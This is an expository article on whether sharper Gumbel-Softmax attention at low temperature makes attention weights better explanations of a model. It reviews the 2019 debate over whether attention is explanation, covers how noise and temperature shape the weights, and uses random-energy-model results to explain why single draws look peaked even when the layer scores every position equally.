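# Gumbel-Softmax attention at low temperature: does sharper attention explain a model better?

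## Attention weights and what it takes for them to explain a prediction

An attention layer in a neural network combines information from many positions in an input, such as the words of a sentence. It gives each position a non-negative attention weight, and the weights add up to one. People often draw these weights as a heat map over the text and interpret the darkest words as the reason for the model's output. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about how sound this interpretation is.

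A heat map of attention weights is of little use when every word has nearly the same shade. One obvious remedy is to force the attention onto fewer positions, but does sharper attention explain the model better? In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) replaced the usual softmax function with a randomised version, the Gumbel-Softmax. In most of their models, the order of the weights matched an outside measure of importance at least as well as before. How much that result matters depends on what a weight does inside the network and what we expect from an explanation.

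### What a weight does

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a film review is positive, and its input is the four words "the plot was dull". The network first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers. An encoder then converts the four vectors into four hidden states, h₁ to h₄, one per position. The simplest encoder, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each word separately. A convolutional network combines each word with its neighbours. A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) carries information along the whole sentence in both directions, so the hidden state at "dull" usually contains information about the other words too.

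The attention layer computes one number for each hidden state, its score s (also called a logit). The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose the scores are 0, 1, 0 and 2. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72, 1 and 7.39, which total 12.11, and dividing by that total gives weights of roughly 0.08, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.61. The layer then forms the weighted sum c = Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ, a single vector of the same length as one hidden state. The output layer multiplies c by a learned vector θ and squashes the result into a probability. Because c is a sum, the product splits up by position:

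θ·c = a₁(θ·h₁) + a₂(θ·h₂) + a₃(θ·h₃) + a₄(θ·h₄)

If θ·h is 0, −0.5, 0 and −3 at the four positions, the total is −1.94 and the probability of a positive review is about 0.13. Nearly all of that total comes from "dull". But each term is the weight multiplied by θ·h, so a position with a weight of 0.61 contributes nothing if its θ·h is zero. If θ·h is the same at every position, the weights don't affect the total, since they sum to one.

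Several formulas can produce the scores, and Wen and colleagues compared three. Each can take a query q, a vector that represents, for example, the question in a question-answering task.

- Additive: sᵢ = w · tanh(W hᵢ + V q)
- Scaled dot-product: sᵢ = (hᵢ · q) / √m
- Deep: sᵢ = D(W hᵢ + V q)

Training sets the vector w and the matrices W and V. The number m is the length of a hidden state, and D is a stack of fully connected layers with a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) between them. Plain classification has no query, so the additive and deep formulas lose the term in q, and the dot-product score becomes w·hᵢ with a learned w. The additive formula limits how uneven the weights can get, because tanh stays between −1 and 1 and the score therefore cannot exceed the sum of the absolute values in w. The other two formulas have no such limit.

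### How peaked the weights are

Attention weights are peaked when most of the total is on a few positions. One measure of this is entropy, H = −Σᵢ aᵢ ln aᵢ, given here in nats. Lower entropy means more peaked weights. Equal weights on four positions have an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39, the weights in the film example have 1.05, and a single weight of one has zero. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured entropy across the layers of OPT-1.3B, a small language model, and found that it fell from 3.91 nats in the first layer to 0.79 in the 23rd. That is equivalent to going from equal weights on about 50 positions to equal weights on about two.

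The other measure is the sum of squared weights, Σᵢ aᵢ². It is 0.25 for four equal weights, 0.44 in the film example and 1 when one position has all the weight, so here a higher value means more peaked attention. Its reciprocal, which is 4, 2.3 and 1 in these three cases, works as an effective number of positions.

Entropy and the sum of squares usually agree on which of two sets of weights is more peaked, but not always. The weights 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 have lower entropy than 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 (0.69 against 0.94), so they are more peaked by that measure. They are less peaked by the sum of squares (0.50 against 0.52). The measures can disagree because entropy is more sensitive to the small weights than the sum of squares is, and less sensitive to the largest one.

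### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, or if it matches what a human annotator would mark. It is faithful if it reflects what determined the model's output. A heat map that highlights "dull" is plausible whether or not the network relied on that word. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) stresses that the two properties are independent, since a model may work in ways that no person would think of, and a faithful account of it would then look odd.

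Only people can judge whether an explanation is plausible. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, ran human studies on tasks where attention agrees with other importance measures. They tested whether attention heat maps increased people's trust in and reliance on the model, and concluded that attention cannot be an explanation. Judging faithfulness requires a comparison with the model itself. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for faithfulness: the importance scores must predict, within some tolerance, the effects of interventions on the model, and training must have prepared the model for those kinds of interventions. For example, a network that was never trained on sentences with missing words may react to the gaps themselves.

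The more common test compares attention weights with feature importance, which can be measured in two ways. The gradient method measures how fast the output changes with a small change in the input at one word. The leave-one-out method deletes the word, reruns the model and records how much the output changes. Both methods give each word a score, and one can check whether the attention weights rank the words in the same order. Kendall's coefficient measures this agreement as the number of word pairs on which the two rankings agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

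Mutual information is the yardstick that Wen and colleagues chose. It measures how much knowing a hidden state reduces uncertainty about the model's output:

I(H; Y) = Σ p(h, y) ln [ p(h, y) / (p(h) p(y)) ]

Here y runs over the outputs and h over groups of similar hidden states. If the model answers "positive" half the time and the group always determines the answer, the mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the group has no bearing on the answer, it is zero. Estimating the probabilities in the formula requires many texts, so Wen and colleagues pooled the hidden states with the largest weight in each text, then those with the second largest, and so on, and estimated one value for each rank. Each value therefore describes a rank across a whole dataset, not the importance of a word in one sentence. It also measures information that a hidden state contains, which the output layer may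 not use.

### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that faithful weights should agree with feature importance, and that very different weights should lead to different outputs. They trained models on film reviews, news, tweets and hospital notes, and also on answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

With a BiLSTM encoder, the average Kendall coefficient between weights and gradients ranged from 0.08, on newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, to 0.47, on one class of a diabetes task. With an encoder that handles each word separately, the averages were higher, from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace conceded that long texts could lower the coefficient because they contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise. But this is unlikely to fully explain the low BiLSTM values, because on almost every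 dataset, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with the BiLSTM's weights.

They then kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. Randomly shuffling the weights often changed the output very little, even where one position had held a large weight. For each text, they also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01, and they often found some close to the maximum possible distance. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. Diabetes was an exception because, when the notes indicated the disease, the prediction depended on a few telltale words, and moving attention away from them changed it.

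They also checked whether peaked weights were harder to replace, as we would expect if such weights were better explanations. They found only a weak tendency in that direction. Every dataset had many texts with a large maximum weight for which a very different set of weights did equally well.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but disputed the substitute weights. They objected that the attention layer learns together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace had set its weights by hand, separately for each text, so no trained model had produced them. A typical film review in the data has 179 words, which the classifier reduces to a single number. With that much freedom, it is not surprising that some other weighting gives the same number. The existence of a second explanation also does not make the first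 one false.

They also tested whether the tasks needed attention. When they froze all weights to be equal, the F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. Where equal weights work just as well, we learn little about attention in general from finding that shuffling the weights does no harm.

To meet their own standard, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole rival models to copy the original's outputs while keeping their attention weights far from the original's. This worked on all four datasets, though to a lesser degree than the text-by-text search. They then imposed each set of weights on a simple network that processes each word alone. On film reviews, it reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the rival model's. The exception was a task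 on types of anaemia, where the rival weights worked as well as the originals.

So trained attention does pick out useful words, but this is a weaker property than faithfulness. A simple network can benefit from an LSTM's attention weights even if the LSTM itself hardly depended on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter defended attention as *an* explanation, in a sense closer to plausible than to faithful, and wrote that the rival models should give pause to anyone who wants the one true explanation of a prediction.

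Later work suggests that the hidden states matter as much as the weights. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020), shuffling the weights made little difference to an ordinary LSTM on several datasets, but a large difference once training had made the hidden states less alike. This fits the film example, where the weights have less influence as the values of θ·h become more alike. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) raised the more practical objection that saliency methods, such as gradients, already exist to provide faithful importance scores for input words.

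### Where the dispute stands in 2025 and 2026

The models of 2019 mostly had one set of attention weights per text. A transformer, the design behind current language models, has many attention layers, each with several parallel sets of weights called heads, so there is no single heat map to accept or reject. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) found that, at least for some models, the average over all heads is a poor guide to which parts of a text influenced the output. They then gave each head its own coefficient, fitted on 2,000 examples with 32 random deletions each, so that the combined weights predicted the effect of removing text. On new texts, this did about as well as methods that run many deletions for every text. The attention weights evidently contain information about influence, but deletion experiments were needed to identify which heads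 contain it.

Raising a weight, however, may do nothing. Dangal and Shakya added a constant to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in four small language models, which increased the attention on those words by 16 to 24%. Two models showed no effect on retrieval from context, one showed preliminary signs of harm, and in the last the effects roughly cancelled out. The intervention was small in absolute terms because the weights started at around 0.01, and the increase was measured only over short distances.

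Even within one network, how well attention weights reflect a layer's importance can depend on the input. Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, studied a detector of fake speech that attends over 13 layers of a speech encoder, and removed those layers from the attention one at a time. The correlation between a layer's attention and the damage done by removing it was 0.62 for replayed recordings and −0.28 for synthetic speech. With only 13 layers, neither correlation is precise. The attention map was almost perfectly stable under resampling, but that stability did not indicate whether it was faithful. *CVTA* (2026), a forecasting model for irregular time series, passed a similar test, in which zeroing the weights of its three most attended variables clearly and consistently worsened its predictions.

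Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention gives a partial signal, useful for forming hypotheses that researchers must then test by intervention. Few recent results contradict this. Whether attention explains a prediction is now a question about a particular model on a particular task.

### Why nearly equal weights are suspect

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, came closest to testing how the size of a gap between attention weights matters. They set the largest weight in trained text classifiers to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and measured how much the output changed. They did the same with a randomly chosen position and compared the two effects.

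Even when the top weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, removing the top position often had barely more effect than removing the random one. In 84 to 90% of test texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. In image recognition, *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared two kinds of heat map for the same classifier. The sharper maps were less faithful because the network used evidence from the whole hand and they left much of it out. Those maps come from gradients rather than an attention layer, so the parallel is loose, but the same could happen to a text model whose evidence is spread across many words.

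The evidence that flat weights explain predictions poorly is more consistent. Serrano and Smith found that the top position usually did matter more than the random one, and that when it mattered less, the two weights tended to be nearly tied. Similarly, Wen and colleagues compared whole models and found that those whose weight order matched mutual information poorly tended to have more uniform weights. The softmax formula makes this plausible, since weights of 0.26 and 0.24 come from scores that differ by only 0.08, and a slightly different training run could reverse their order. A ranking of nearly equal weights is therefore weak evidence of which positions matter more.

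## How a Gumbel-Softmax attention layer computes its weights

Wen and colleagues replaced softmax(s) with softmax((s + g)/τ), where τ = 0.8 and g is a random number that the layer draws separately for each position. The noise g can change which position gets the largest weight, but the temperature τ can only change how large that weight is.

### Picking one position at random

The noise comes from an older sampling method, the Gumbel-max trick, which picks one position at random so that each position's chance equals its softmax weight. The method doesn't need to compute the weights. It adds independent Gumbel noise to every score and picks the position with the highest total.

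A Gumbel random number is g = −log(−log u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For example, u = 0.26 gives g ≈ −0.3 and u = 0.74 gives g ≈ 1.2. Gumbel numbers have a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 1.28, and large positive values are more common than large negative ones.

Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions*, explain why the trick works by relating it to waiting times. Let X = −log u. This is an exponential random number, which describes the wait for an event that happens on average once per unit of time. Since g = −log X, the noisy score is

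sᵢ + gᵢ = −log( Xᵢ / exp(sᵢ) )

The position with the highest noisy score is therefore the one with the smallest Xᵢ / exp(sᵢ). This ratio is the waiting time for an event that happens exp(sᵢ) times per unit of time on average, so a higher score sᵢ means a shorter average wait. The position whose event happens first has the highest noisy score. Huijben and colleagues give the example of a poster presentation where an average of eight students and two professors arrive per hour. The first person to arrive is a student with probability 8/(8 + 2), or 0.8.

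To get the general result, write rᵢ for exp(sᵢ). Position i wins at time t if its event happens at t and all the others happen later. Adding up over all possible times gives

P(i wins) = ∫ rᵢ exp(−rᵢt) · Πⱼ≠ᵢ exp(−rⱼt) dt = rᵢ / Σⱼ rⱼ

where t runs from zero to infinity. The right-hand side is the softmax weight of position i.

### From one winner to a set of weights

The trick is unsuitable for training a network by gradient descent. A small change in a score usually leaves the winner as it was, so the derivative is zero and training gets no signal about which way to move the score. In 2016 two groups independently published the same solution: Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*. They kept the noise but replaced the maximum with a softmax at temperature τ:

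aᵢ = exp((sᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((sⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The distribution of these weights has two names, "Gumbel-Softmax" and "Concrete". Jang and colleagues use the logarithm of a probability where an attention layer uses a score. This doesn't change the weights, because the log-probability and the score differ by the same constant at every position, which cancels in the softmax.

Because the weights are random, they have a probability density, which is higher for combinations of weights that are more likely to occur. For n positions it is

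p(a₁, …, aₙ) = (n − 1)! τⁿ⁻¹ Πₖ [ rₖ aₖ^(−τ−1) / Σᵢ rᵢ aᵢ^(−τ) ]

Maddison and colleagues derived the density of the weights from the density of the noisy scores. They changed variables to the weights and integrated out the overall size of the exponentials, which doesn't affect the weights.

The formula is easiest to understand for two positions with equal scores. An ordinary softmax always gives each of them 0.5. At τ = 1 the density equals 1 everywhere, so the first weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The density at an even split is always equal to τ, so at 0.8 nearly equal weights are a little rarer than at 1. (With many positions the draws can become much more peaked than this.)

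Maddison and colleagues also proved two properties that matter for reading the weights as an explanation:

- Rounding: position i gets the largest weight with probability exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), whatever the temperature.
- Zero temperature: as τ approaches zero, one weight goes to 1 and the rest go to 0. The probability that position i is the one that goes to 1 is again its softmax weight.

Both follow from the Gumbel-max trick. Dividing the noisy scores by a positive number and taking exponentials don't change their order, so the highest noisy score always gets the largest weight.

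### An example with three positions

Suppose an attention layer gives three positions the scores 2, 1 and 0.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Softmax | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Tempered softmax, τ = 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Noise in one pass | −0.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Noisy score | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Gumbel-Softmax draw, τ = 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
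| Same noise, τ = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Same noise, τ = 5 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

The tempered softmax, which has no noise, moves some weight to position 1 and keeps the positions in the same order. In the Gumbel-Softmax draw, position 2 gets the most weight because its noise is 1.5 higher than position 1's and its score is only 1 lower. With the same noise, position 2 also gets the most weight at temperatures of 0.1 and 5.

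Over many passes, position 1 gets the largest weight 67% of the time, whatever the temperature. Lowering τ concentrates the weight on whichever position has the largest share, even when that is position 2 or 3. So a heat map from a single low-temperature draw can show nearly all the weight on one position even though the layer scored another position higher.

Dividing the scores by 0.8 before adding the noise, instead of after, raises position 1's chance of winning from 67% to 73%. Changing the scale of the noise also changes which position wins, as Huijben and colleagues show. In the standard formula, however, τ divides the score and the noise together, so it doesn't affect which position wins.

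Because the difference between two Gumbel numbers follows a logistic distribution, the noise reverses the order of two positions with probability 1 / (1 + exp(d)), where d is the gap between their scores. Other positions don't affect this probability, which is 27% for a gap of 1 and 12% for a gap of 2. The three scores all keep their original order in only 49% of passes.

When two weights are nearly equal, such as 0.26 and 0.24, the noise reverses their order in 48% of passes. It can also make the weights much less equal: if two positions have the same score, one gets at least four times the weight of the other in half of all draws at τ = 0.8. A single draw therefore often replaces an uninformative near-tie with a large, mostly random difference. If the method makes a model's attention more informative, it must be because training produces better scores or hidden states, or because the measurement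 averages over enough texts to reduce the effect of the noise.

### Soft draws and rounded draws

The layer can be built to use the draw as it is or to round it. An unrounded draw such as 0.33, 0.62 and 0.05 includes every hidden state in the weighted sum. Rounding turns it into 0, 1 and 0, so the sum is just the hidden state at position 2.

Rounding brings back the zero-derivative problem. Jang and colleagues got around it by computing the output from the rounded weights and the derivatives from the soft ones, which they called the straight-through version. *Joint Spatial and Layer Attention for Convolutional Networks* (2019) applied this to an image network that picks one of its layers to attend to at each step, with a temperature that falls during training. PyTorch, a popular deep-learning library, provides both the soft and straight-through versions in *torch.nn.functional.gumbel_softmax*.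 The programmer switches between them with one argument, and soft draws are the default.

The function takes scores as input. If someone applies an ordinary softmax first and passes in the resulting weights, the noise is large compared with the differences between them. In the three-position example, the function would treat 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 as scores, and position 1 would get the largest weight only 45% of the time.

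Rounded weights make a single pass easier to explain. The attention layer used only one hidden state, so there is no need to interpret a weight of 0.05. But chance partly determined which hidden state it used. With soft weights, a position without the largest weight can still affect the output.

Hard attention, in which a layer picks a single position, existed before Gumbel-Softmax. According to *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* (2018), it trains on one sampled position at a time instead of on a whole distribution. *Attention* (2023) attributes its weaker performance to this sampling. On this view, hard attention gives a noisy estimate of the average over positions that soft attention computes exactly. Maddison and colleagues likewise wrote that computing the average is always better when it is feasible. For one attention layer this is easy, since the average is just the weighted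 sum. A text classifier with ordinary attention therefore doesn't need Gumbel-Softmax for its original purpose, which was to train networks that have to make discrete choices. Wen and colleagues used it only to make the weights less even.

### What to do with the noise at test time

The three main options after training are to draw new noise for each prediction, to average over many draws, and to remove the noise. These can produce quite different heat maps for the same text.

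Wen and colleagues do not report whether they left the noise on when they measured their models, an omission that Huijben and colleagues found to be common. Most researchers who did report their choice had removed the noise, including in some work on hard attention. Where the choice wasn't reported, Huijben and colleagues assume that the noise usually stayed on, since that requires no change to the code. Standard software supports this assumption. The PyTorch function has no argument for turning the noise off, and NVIDIA's *Source code for physicsnemo.nn.module.gumbel_softmax* draws new noise every time the layer runs, in training or afterwards. To get weights without noise, a programmer has to replace the function with an ordinary softmax of s/τ. It seems more likely than not that Wen and colleagues left the noise on, but this is an inference.

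When the layer draws new noise for each prediction, its weights change from pass to pass even if the text and the model stay the same. A heat map of one draw correctly shows the weights the layer used in that pass. But it describes the model poorly, because the next pass may give the most weight to a different word and may also change the prediction.

Pei, Wang and Szarvas (2021) used this variation in *Transformer Uncertainty Estimation with Hierarchical Stochastic Attention*. They kept the noise on, ran each input ten times, averaged the predictions and treated their spread as a measure of the model's uncertainty. One task was to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English. The model was right in all ten passes for "nora sent the book to london", but in only seven of ten for "which book did each author recommend ?". A heat map from any of the other three passes would have shown the attention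 weights for a wrong answer.

Repeated passes can also reveal something about the weights that a single heat map can't. In Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang (2026), in *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention*, the attention layers of an already trained model pick ν positions at random, with the softmax weights as probabilities, and each position's new weight is its share of the picks. The variance of the layer's output is then

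(1/ν) Σᵢ aᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

for each component of the output, where vᵢ is the value that position i contributes and v̄ is the weighted average. The variance is large when attention is divided among positions that contribute different things. It is small when one position has nearly all the weight, or when the positions contribute much the same. Hence, if the weights vary a lot between passes and the output hardly moves, it makes little difference which position wins, and a heat map of the weights explains little. This resembles the shuffling test of Jain and Wallace, except that here the noise does the shuffling and favours positions with high scores.

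The result of averaging many draws depends on whether the draws are rounded or soft. The average of rounded draws approaches the ordinary softmax weights, because each position wins with probability equal to its softmax weight. In the example, the average approaches 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at any τ. The heat map then matches that of a plain softmax on the same scores, apart from sampling error. After 100 draws, the error in the first weight is typically about 0.05. Separating weights of 0.26 and 0.24 with reasonable confidence takes around 5,000 draws. The softmax formula gives these weights directly, so there is little point in estimating them by sampling.

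Jang and colleagues show that the average of soft draws is close to the softmax weights at low temperatures and approaches equal weights at high ones. For two positions with scores of 1 and 0, the softmax gives the first a weight of 0.73 and the tempered softmax at 0.8 gives it 0.78, but the average of many soft draws at 0.8 is about 0.68. So although individual draws are often very uneven, the mean attention is more even than an ordinary softmax. Averaging does restore the order of the scores, which individual draws can change.

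A user can average either the weights or the predictions, and the results differ. For the film review "the plot was dull", the softmax weights gave a probability of 0.13. If the layer rounds each draw, the model predicts 0.05 when "dull" is picked, 0.38 when "plot" is picked and 0.50 when either of the other words is picked. These predictions average 0.20, because the output layer squashes the total into a probability, and squashing an average is not the same as averaging the squashed values. Yadav and colleagues note that in deep networks, too, random picks leave the average output of a single attention layer unchanged, but not exactly the average prediction of the whole network. A heat map of averaged weights therefore corresponds to the prediction of 0.13, not to the average prediction of 0.20.

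**Removing the noise** gives the tempered softmax, which is 0.73, 0.21 and 0.06 in the example. If the layer also rounds, position 1 gets all the weight every time. The heat map stays the same between passes, and its order always matches the order of the scores. This is the most convenient option for someone who wants one explanation per prediction.

Removing the noise at test time is risky because the rest of the network learned from noisy weights and now gets a kind of input it rarely received in training. The risk depends on how much the noise still affected the weights at the end of training. *Online and Linear-Time Attention by Enforcing Monotonic Alignments* (2017) describes a case where removal should be fairly safe. Its attention mechanism moves through the input and decides at each position whether to stop. Normally distributed noise during training encouraged stopping probabilities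 close to 0 or 1, so a simple threshold could replace the random decisions at test time. In the three-position example, removal is riskier because the noise still makes the top position lose a third of the time. In the original Gumbel-Softmax papers, Jang and colleagues and Maddison and colleagues rounded at test time but continued to sample, so they kept the noise.

The choice also affects how to read the comparison by Wen and colleagues, which groups hidden states by the rank of their weights. If they removed the noise, the weights have the same ranking as the scores. The temperature cannot have changed that ranking directly, so any improvement over softmax must come from what the model learned in training. If they kept the noise, many of the top-ranked hidden states did not have the highest score in their text. With scores like those in the example, this would be true of about one in three.

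## Why temperatures below one give peaked weights

A Gumbel-Softmax layer adds random noise to its scores and divides them by the temperature τ. "Low temperature" describes only the division, but on a text of ordinary length the noise can account for most of the extra peakedness, and it would do so even if the layer had learned nothing.

### Dividing the scores and adding noise

In the earlier example of two positions with scores of 1 and 0, the first position's weight was 0.73 with an ordinary softmax, 0.78 with the tempered softmax at 0.8 and about 0.68 in the mean attention. Maddison and colleagues give a formula for its weight in a single draw:

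a₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 + L)/τ))

Here L is the difference between the two Gumbel numbers. The table extends the comparison to other temperatures.

| | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempered softmax, first position | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Mean attention, first position | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Draws in which either weight exceeds 0.9 | 91% | 58% | 38% | 27% | 0% |

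As the temperature falls, the tempered softmax approaches 1 and more draws become very uneven, but mean attention never rises above 0.73. Jang and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted single draws and their averages separately at temperatures from 0.1 to 10.

The average stays low because some of the uneven draws favour the lower-scoring position and partly offset those that favour the higher-scoring one. At τ = 0.8, the first position gets more than 0.9 of the weight in 32% of draws, and the second does in 6%.

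The Gumbel-max trick gives a more exact explanation. A softmax weight is a position's chance of having the highest noisy score, and a Gumbel-Softmax draw is a softmax of scores that already contain noise. Its average is therefore the probability of winning after two lots of noise:

mean attention of position i = P(sᵢ + gᵢ + τgᵢ′ is the highest)

where g′ is a second, independent set of Gumbel numbers. The extra noise makes it harder for the higher of two scores to win. As τ approaches zero, the second lot of noise disappears and the mean attention rises to the softmax weight, but no further. A noise-free softmax would need a temperature of about 1.35 to give the first position 0.68. So for this pair of scores, a heat map averaged over the noise at τ = 0.8 looks as if it came from a layer with a high temperature.

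Another measure is the sum of squared weights, which is higher when the weights are more peaked. It is 0.61 for the ordinary softmax and 0.65 for the tempered softmax at 0.8. Single draws average 0.70 with noise but no division (τ = 1), and 0.74 with both. The mean attention is the least peaked, at 0.56. Even with only two positions, noise adds more to the peakedness of a draw than division does, and the difference is much larger with more positions.

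### Why one is a threshold

Suppose that a text has n positions and that all of them have the same score. Without noise, every position gets a weight of 1/n at any temperature, because there are no gaps for the division to widen. With noise, each position's unnormalised weight is exp(g/τ), apart from a factor that cancels. Since g = −log X, where X is an exponential random number, this is X^(−1/τ), and the probability that it exceeds some large number z is

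P(exp(g/τ) > z) = 1 − exp(−z^(−τ)) ≈ z^(−τ)

This is a power law with exponent τ, so very large values are fairly common. At τ = 0.8, for example, values above 1,000 are still about a sixth as common as values above 100.

Whether one of these unnormalised weights can dominate the sum depends on how fast the largest grows with n compared with the total. The expected number of positions with a weight above z is about n·z^(−τ). This equals one when z = n^(1/τ), so the largest weight is typically around n^(1/τ).

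Above a temperature of one, an unnormalised weight has a finite average, so the total grows in proportion to n. At τ = 2, when the text becomes 100 times longer, the largest unnormalised weight grows only about 10-fold, while the total grows about 100-fold. The largest share therefore falls to about a tenth of its previous value.

When the temperature τ is below one, the average unnormalised weight is infinite. At τ = 0.8, making a text 100 times longer makes its largest unnormalised weight about 316 times larger. The total grows by about the same factor, because a few very large weights make up much of it. The largest weight's share of the total therefore does not shrink towards zero as the text gets longer.

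Physicists have known this behaviour since the 1980s from the random energy model, which describes a disordered material with a huge number of possible states, each with an independent random energy. The probability of a state is proportional to exp(−energy/temperature), which is a softmax of random scores. Bouchaud and Mézard (1997) analysed the sum of these terms in *Universality Classes for Extreme Value Statistics* and found the same division. A few terms dominate the sum when the power-law exponent is below one, while every term contributes little when it is above one.

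The closest match to attention is in Jana (2005), in *Exponential Random Energy Model*. In the usual version of the model, the energies become more spread out as the system grows. Jana instead kept their distribution fixed, as it is for the noise in an attention layer, and gave it exponential tails. Gumbel noise has an exponential tail on its upper side, which is the side that produces large weights. Jana proved that the weights change behaviour at a temperature of exactly one:

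- Above one, the distribution becomes uniform. In attention terms, the first half of a long text gets almost exactly half of the total weight in nearly every draw.
- Below one, the weights, sorted from largest to smallest, approach a random pattern called the Poisson-Dirichlet distribution. The largest weights don't shrink to zero however many states there are.

For that pattern, Derrida and Mottishaw (2024), in *Generalizations of Parisi's replica symmetry breaking and overlaps in random energy models*, give the average sum of squared weights as 1 − μ, where μ is the exponent of the power law. For Gumbel noise, μ = τ, so

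E[Σᵢ aᵢ²] → 1 − τ as n grows

At τ = 0.8 the limit is 0.2, the same as for five equal weights. An ordinary softmax over n equal scores gives 1/n, which goes to zero as n grows. These papers are about physics. Applying their formulas to attention is a calculation, not an experimental finding, and it assumes equal scores and independent noise at each position.

### What the limit looks like in one heat map

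The weights vary widely between draws. In the same text, one draw may put nearly all the weight on a single word and the next may divide it among dozens. According to Derrida and Mottishaw's formulas, the square of the sum of squared weights averages (1 − μ)(3 − 2μ)/3. At a temperature of 0.8, the sum therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.23, which is larger than its average of 0.2. This variation remains in longer texts.

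Bouchaud and Mézard also derived how often weights of each size occur. Integrating their formula gives the expected number of positions with a weight above w:

[sin(πτ)/(πτ)] · ((1 − w)/w)^τ

At τ = 0.8 the first factor is 0.234. In a very long text with equal scores, one word therefore gets more than half of the total weight in about 23% of draws. On average, 1.4 words get more than a tenth each, and about nine get more than a hundredth. A reader would probably think such a heat map clearly shows which words mattered, although the layer scored all of them equally.

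The limit of 0.2 is for very long texts. For shorter ones, we can calculate the average sum of squared weights numerically, again with equal scores:

| | 2 positions | 20 positions | 100 positions | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, any temperature | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Single draws, τ = 1 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Single draws, τ = 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The threshold at one is much less sharp in practice than in the theorem. At τ = 1 the sum goes to zero only about as fast as 1/log n, so it is still 0.18 with 100 positions. Adding noise at τ = 1 raises the sum from 0.01 to 0.18, and lowering the temperature to 0.8 raises it by another 0.10. At this length, noise causes most of the peakedness, and a temperature slightly above one would also give quite uneven draws.

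This affects how to interpret Wen and colleagues' finding that the weights became less even. If they measured the weights with the noise on, some of that change would have occurred even in a layer that scored every word the same, so uneven weights would be poor evidence that the layer had learned to pick out important words. If they removed the noise before measuring, it can't have made the weights uneven directly, so the cause must be the division by 0.8 or the learned scores.

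### Why attention without noise flattens on long inputs

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved a theorem that seems to contradict the results above. They considered a softmax at any fixed temperature, with scores that always stay between some minimum and maximum. Let δ be the difference between the highest and lowest score. Then every weight satisfies

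(1/n) · exp(−δ/τ) ≤ aᵢ ≤ (1/n) · exp(δ/τ)

An attention weight is largest when one position has the maximum possible score and all others have the minimum. Its numerator is then fixed, while its denominator is a sum of n terms, each at least a fixed size. Every weight must therefore shrink in proportion to 1/n as the input gets longer, which Veličković and colleagues call dispersion.

They then showed that the condition holds in transformers with a finite vocabulary. Each layer applies continuous functions to vectors from a limited range, or averages such vectors, so its outputs also stay within a limited range, and the scores are bounded whatever the length of the text. This second theorem doesn't cover the simpler text classifiers in Wen and colleagues' experiments, but the inequality applies to any attention layer with bounded scores, including layers that use the additive formula.

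Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set. Trained on sets of up to 16 items, it put nearly all its weight on the correct item. As they doubled the size of the set, the weights spread out and eventually became almost uniform. They also measured δ in two versions of the language model Gemma on a piece of code about 4,000 tokens long. The average over attention heads was 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one, though individual heads ranged from 0.09 to 32.7.

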